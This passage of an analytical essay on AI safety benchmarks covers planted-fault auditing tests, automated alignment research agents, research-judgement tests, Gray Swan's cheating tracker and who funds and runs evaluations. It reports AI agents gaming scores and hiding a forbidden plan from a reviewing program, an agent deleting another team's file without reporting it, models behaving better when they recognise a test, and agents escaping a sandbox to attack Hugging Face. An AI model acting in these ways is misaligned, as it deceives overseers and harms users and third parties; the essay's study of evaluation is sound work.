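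But these are separate studies, and their results cannot be compared directly. The fine-tuning study used only the seven small models that had passed its check, while *Distill to Detect* looked for different faults altogether. There is also no held-out data. Sheshadri and colleagues published the models, the training data and the list of behaviours for anyone to use. A team can now tune its tools on the same faults it later reports finding, and a language model trained since March 2026 may have had the answers in its training data. Sheshadri's team developed its own tools on 12 of the 56 models, although it kept the other eight behaviours out of that work.

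Organisers could fix much of this by copying CASP. Planting faults is largely automatic, so they could make new models for each round and keep the faults secret until it ended. They should also include some models with no planted fault and penalise false alarms. Word error rate counted invented words as well as missed ones, but an AuditBench investigator can make nine false accusations in every audit without penalty.

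### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Even a well-run contest would test investigators only on planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their models unusually easy to audit. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, but a fault that develops over months of ordinary training may leave more diffuse traces.

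There is some evidence that the difference between planted and natural faults matters. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles. They made oracles from two models with planted obsessions, one with Italian food and one with military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's obsession but tended to miss its own. The researchers found the same pattern in 20 models with secret words. When researchers plant a fault, they can build the oracle from a copy of the model that never had it. If a natural fault arose early in training, there may be no such copy. The oracle could then miss the fault, and comparing the model with an earlier version might reveal no difference.

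The answer key is also incomplete, because AuditBench's referee knows about only one fault per model. Llama had faults of its own before anyone planted more, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. An investigator who reports one of these is correct but gets no credit. In a speech test, by contrast, the transcript contains every word, so the referee can mark everything the recogniser prints.

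The scores are still useful, but more for ruling tools out than for approving them. If a tool cannot find a fault that researchers planted crudely, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtle one in a commercial model. Success on planted faults is weaker evidence that a tool works, particularly when it comes mostly from document-trained models. Marks's idea of also testing on released models with known faults could strengthen that evidence, much as moving the Toronto network to PASCAL strengthened the ImageNet result.

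### AI agents that reduce measured failures

Researchers can also get a right answer without planting a fault, by picking a failure that existing tests already measure and scoring a piece of research by how much it reduces that failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this for ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. They conclude only that automating research on "well-characterized failures" may soon be practical.

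For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared the results. The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

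If a model answers honestly 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to full honesty. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which drops sharply if any one result is low. A method that closes 90, 90 and 5 per cent of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 62 but scores only 34, less than a method that closes 50 per cent on all three, which scores 50.

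The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for flattery to 96 per cent for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Chen and colleagues took more precautions against overfitting than most designers of safety tests. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the model's scores on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The researchers also kept back one further test for each failure, and the top method did better than the untrained model on all ten. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked on a single test instead of several, their improvements did not generalise, which suggests that steering safety research with one number may be unwise.

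The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. Twenty-eight experienced researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test or improve it. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result does show that cheap, repeated scoring lets agents search on a scale people can't match, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 the researchers earned.

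Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated a test or hid a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their proposals. The rate is low, but the researchers warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

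Agents scored even higher in an earlier experiment on a narrower problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap to a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000.

### Scoring judgement about research

Much safety research has no test that could serve as the target. Someone has to judge which problems matter and which proposals are worth the time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to score this judgment by asking AI models to pick the better of two research proposals and checking whether experienced safety researchers had made the same choice.

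Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, a colleague from the other pair preferred it too only 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that the researcher made after discussion and with strong confidence. For the benchmark, they also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that an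 expert would choose the official answer 77 per cent of the time.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60 per cent of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Fable 5 reached 60 per cent only at its highest reasoning effort, and scored 48 per cent at a low one. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent 19 times in 20, so Fable 5's lead over the others is weak evidence of better judgement.

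The models made some of their mistakes because they gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When they weren't shown the question, they scored 17 points higher on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

The official answers are a more serious problem. Each one is the opinion of a single confident researcher, and one commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Choosing the pairs on which people were confident also removed most of the difficult decisions, where good judgement would be most valuable. Experts can also agree and be wrong. Most vision researchers in 2011 would probably have marked down a proposal to train a large neural network on ImageNet.

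### Which safety research can be scored

AI models do much better on a test of research judgement that relies on results instead of opinions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems typical of AI development. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate program wrote the code. The score depends on how much computing a model needs to match the best human expert. The expert used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to match them (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

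TasteVal supplies the problem, while TASTE partly tests the choice of problem, so the contrast does not prove that the models' judgement is better than TASTE suggests. It does show why a score based on results is easier to believe. When a model beats the experts on TasteVal, they can look at the experiments. On TASTE, a model that disagreed with the experts because it had better judgement would get a lower score.

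Safety research has the same division. Some results can be checked without relying on anyone's taste, such as whether an auditor found a planted fault or whether a training method reduced flattery on new questions. For this reason, frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, includes auditing games and resistance to jailbreaks among the tasks that people can safely hand to AI agents. frmsaul leaves people to decide which numbers are worth raising, and doubts that anyone can easily score whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models. Chen and colleagues also see a problem with scoring failures that are new or very rare, because there is nothing to measure them with.

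Researchers could move some work from the second group to the first. Chen's team carried out all 30 of the human researchers' ideas, so it knows which ones worked. Experts and AI models could read such proposals and predict the results before anyone runs the experiments, which would then show whose predictions were right. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI models to make such forecasts. Proposals for reducing a measured failure would then have a right answer that does not depend on opinion. This would not help with a proposal whose value depends on what some future system will do, because nobody can yet run the experiment that could settle it.

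## Who runs the tests and who accepts the results

DARPA paid for speech research, so it could decide how researchers tested their systems and what they had to disclose. Nobody in AI safety has that much power over the companies that build the leading models. Only those companies can give testers full access to their models, logs and staff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the companies therefore largely decide what testers examine, who does the testing, who pays and how much the public learns.

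### Who chooses, who sees the data and who pays

Companies do much of the safety testing themselves and report it in system cards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, writes in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that companies' internal teams typically assess the risks and that outsiders can support them. O'Brien, Chan and colleagues warn that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own models. They compare self-assessment with three alternatives, in which governments write the tests, work with contractors or give grants to outside groups.

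Self-testing also leaves readers with little they can compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described their tests for chemical and biological misuse. Their reports were among the most detailed available, but each gave useful details that the others left out. Many developers publish much less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch. The companies may have tested others privately.

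The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses its own tests, and taxpayers pay for them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a realistic company network with no planted weaknesses. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A government can learn from such a test how dangerous a model's abilities are, but not which safety method works best.

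NIST, which scored the speech tests in the 1980s, released draft guidance in 2026 on running automated benchmarks for language models. Such guidance can make results easier to compare, but it does not give researchers a common task. The US government also evaluates leading models under a framework that is largely secret. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that almost nobody knew what was in it, even after the government released 132 pages of records. A good result cannot persuade anyone outside the government if the rules of the test are secret.

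MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, comes closer to the speech model. It published an early version of a shared AI safety benchmark in 2024 and has since kept its official test prompts private while releasing others for practice. But it cannot make companies take part, and some of its members build the models it tests.

Commercial testers, such as the security startup Gray Swan, sell their services to AI developers and may also publish results of their own.

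| Tester | Who chooses the test | Who sees the test data | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | The company | The company | The company |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute | British taxpayers |
| NIST (draft guidance) | Whoever follows the guidance | Whoever runs the test | US taxpayers fund the guidance, and testers fund their own tests |
| MLCommons | Its members | The organisers, with some prompts public | Its members |
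| Gray Swan (public tests) | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Gray Swan, which also earns money from developers |

Independent testers can do little without adequate access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside testers often get limited access to a model, little information about it and little time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version shortly before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for some time.

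Some companies have started to give testers access earlier. In March 2026 the nonprofit METR examined the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first assessment of its kind. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments.

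The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that such testers keep full editorial control. It also says they should not do other significant business with the companies they assess or accept payment that depends on their findings.

Embedded testers are in a better position to discover whether a particular company is being careful than researchers who rely on a public benchmark. But their work is more like a financial audit than a speech-recognition contest, because they examine different systems at each company and must keep much of the evidence confidential. Other researchers therefore cannot rerun the assessment with their own methods.

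### What Gray Swan's ranking can prove

Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. Its researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

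The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A model's score is the percentage of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
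| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

A sceptic should accept that the top and bottom models behave very differently in these scenarios. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap of 62 percentage points between them, and neither can selective reporting by developers, because Gray Swan publishes all the results. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

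The order near the top is much less certain. A model would score 0.8 per cent if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's or to Gemini 4 Neon's. More runs of the same scenarios would not help much, because 25 scenarios is a small sample. Even a model that never cheated in any of them could still, by the usual statistical standard, be prone to cheat in 11 per cent of similar scenarios.

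A customer also cannot treat 0.8 per cent as the rate to expect at work, because measured cheating varies widely with the task and the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 attempts checked. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of successful attempts involved cheating, whereas a NIST audit of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs. The denominators differ, but that cannot explain most of the gap. The strictest instructions cut the overall cheating rate in Kouremetis's study from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more under them.

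Some models may also have recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less in the honeypot experiment when told it was in a benchmark. A low score on the tracker could therefore reflect honesty, recognition of the test or both.

A low cheating rate does not mean a model is safer in general. Faisal reports that Google's newest models cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic but were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection.

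The ranking is least useful to a researcher deciding what to try next. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, yet one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. The scores do not show whether a better safety method caused the difference, and Gray Swan cannot make Google explain it.

Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to developers, so it has a reason not to offend them. But it published very poor prompt-injection results for an Nvidia model while working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, which counts against favouritism. Outsiders can download the scores, but they can't check private items for mistakes. Publishing and replacing a few scenarios each year would help them do so.

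Gray Swan already collects new attacks through public contests, in which people try to make anonymous models misbehave. It has held 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In November 2026, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant. However, these contests compare finished models rather than safety methods.

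### What benchmark developers say

Speech researchers came to rely on their shared tests in daily work, but developers of safety benchmarks describe almost the opposite. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of these developers, recruited through professional contacts and social media, for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one at a university, on subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health. The researchers then coded the transcripts by theme.

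The developers wanted their benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but often did not know whether anyone used them. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. Developers in industry evaluated their own companies' systems with internal tests, attempts to break the system, and users' logs and feedback, rather than published benchmarks. One developer suspected that companies publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign.

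Only one of the five developers regularly updated a benchmark. That developer gives each dataset an expiry date because it assumes a prompt stops being a valid test once anyone else has seen it. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They lacked money, new data or any sign that people wanted an update.

They also disagreed about what to do when human judges disagree. The developer of a mental-health benchmark held training sessions and several rounds of marking because even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Another developer thought a benchmark should represent those differences instead of removing them, since people in different countries may recognise different stereotypes. Such a benchmark may reflect people's views on safety more faithfully, but it will be harder to get a single agreed score from it.

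The five people interviewed all came from the researchers' own circles, so their answers don't show how common these habits are. None of them worked mainly on hidden goals or auditing. But earlier interviews with benchmark users, which Li and colleagues cite, also found that many considered benchmarks insufficient for making decisions. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information on who uses each benchmark and share it with the benchmark's developers. This would be cheap, and might give developers a reason to keep their tests up to date.

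### Whether scores have changed decisions

DARPA's officials could show their superiors graphs of speech recognition scores. But there appears to be no well-documented case in which results on a shared AI safety test won new funding for the field, stopped a company from releasing a product, or led a sceptic to say publicly that safety research works.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how companies respond to outside testing. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at the Harvard research centre collected 449 reports by governments, universities and evaluation groups, containing 1,120 findings about leading models. They judged that 179 of these showed a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 per cent), they found no public record that the company had both credited the finding and responded with a specific and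 proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard. Among a wider group of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

A funder who wants proof that safety tests change what companies do would find public evidence for only 25 of these 179 findings. Companies may have fixed some of the other 86 per cent without saying so. Most outside reports are also not shared evaluation tasks.

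Safety benchmarks have had a clearer effect on research. Other groups have reused AuditBench's models and methods, and AI agents have used safety scores to choose between training methods. These changes affect how safety researchers work, but most of those researchers already believed the field was worthwhile.

The UK institute is also trying to direct research towards benchmarks through a funding programme called the Alignment Project. The institute's call for proposals, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, asks for tests in two areas, one of which is scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge. For example, the institute wants a benchmark for the quality of research advice, along with evidence that its scores do not rise simply because models have become more capable. Such evidence would answer the main complaint about safetywashing.

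The other area is control, which means preventing harm even if a model is trying to cause it. The institute wants realistic settings in which a model does a legitimate job, such as writing software, and has a chance to sabotage something. One team designs the attacks and another tries to stop them. The job has to be too hard for a weaker, more trusted model, because otherwise the defenders could give the work to that model.

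The institute's programme is the nearest current equivalent to DARPA's role, since a government is using research money to show what it wants people to measure. But the institute is asking for many different benchmarks, whereas DARPA had several groups compete on one task. The institute could run a similar competition on the best benchmark that comes out of its programme.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and Apollo Research both use the attack to argue for putting outside testers inside AI companies. By September, leaders of several of these companies had promised to do this, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests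 that the attack persuaded them more than any safety benchmark score had.

### Who gains from a good safety score

A company can advertise a high score for programming, and customers can see whether the model helps them. A high safety score is harder to advertise, because customers rarely notice when a disaster has been avoided. A low safety score may put off buyers, attract regulators and provide evidence for a lawsuit.

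Suppose a company thinks its model has a 70 per cent chance of doing well on a safety test. Publishing a good score would bring in $10 million of extra sales, and publishing a bad one would cost $30 million. If the company promises in advance to publish whatever happens, it can expect to lose $2 million (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30). If it tests in private and publishes only a good score, it can expect to gain $7 million, so a company that reasons this way will prefer to test its own model.

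Buyers could change the company's incentives by treating a missing score as a bad one. Hiding a failure would then cost the same $30 million as publishing it, and refusing to take the test would be the worst choice. The company would also gain $4 million for every 10 percentage points it added to its chance of doing well. It could raise that chance by making the model safer, which is how advocates of safety benchmarks hope companies will compete, or by gaming the test.

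This works only if buyers agree on which test to ask for. Otherwise each company can publish results from whichever test suits it. A public ranking like Gray Swan's helps, because the tester doesn't need the developer's permission to include a model that is already on sale. The tester would still need permission to include models that companies use only internally, and the Hugging Face attack began with models of this kind.

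Insurers might be stricter than buyers, since they would have to pay for the accidents. But to set a premium from a safety score, an insurer has to know how scores relate to losses. It could learn this from a few years of claims for common accidents, such as agents deleting customers' files, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose authors include people from the insurance business, also finds that outsiders, insurers included, have no reliable way to check developers' safety claims. There is no good evidence yet that buyers or insurers have made developers compete on a shared safety score.

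Regulators have the most power to reverse the incentives, because they can make every company take the same test. So far they have used little of that power. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers without defining "appropriate".

Some critics think that testing under the current rules does more to protect companies than to restrain them. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that a company should have to prove its system safe, whereas now it may carry on until somebody else proves the system dangerous. The paper quotes the UK institute's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. This is a good argument against treating a passed test as permission to release a model, but a weaker one against testing itself, since a regulator who put the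 burden of proof on companies would still need some way to check their evidence.

A regulator could start by requiring companies to publish their results on a common test, without setting a pass mark. Companies could then no longer hide bad scores, and they would have less reason to cheat than if they needed a certain score to sell a product. A pass mark would make sense only after researchers had shown that models with better scores also cause less harm in use.
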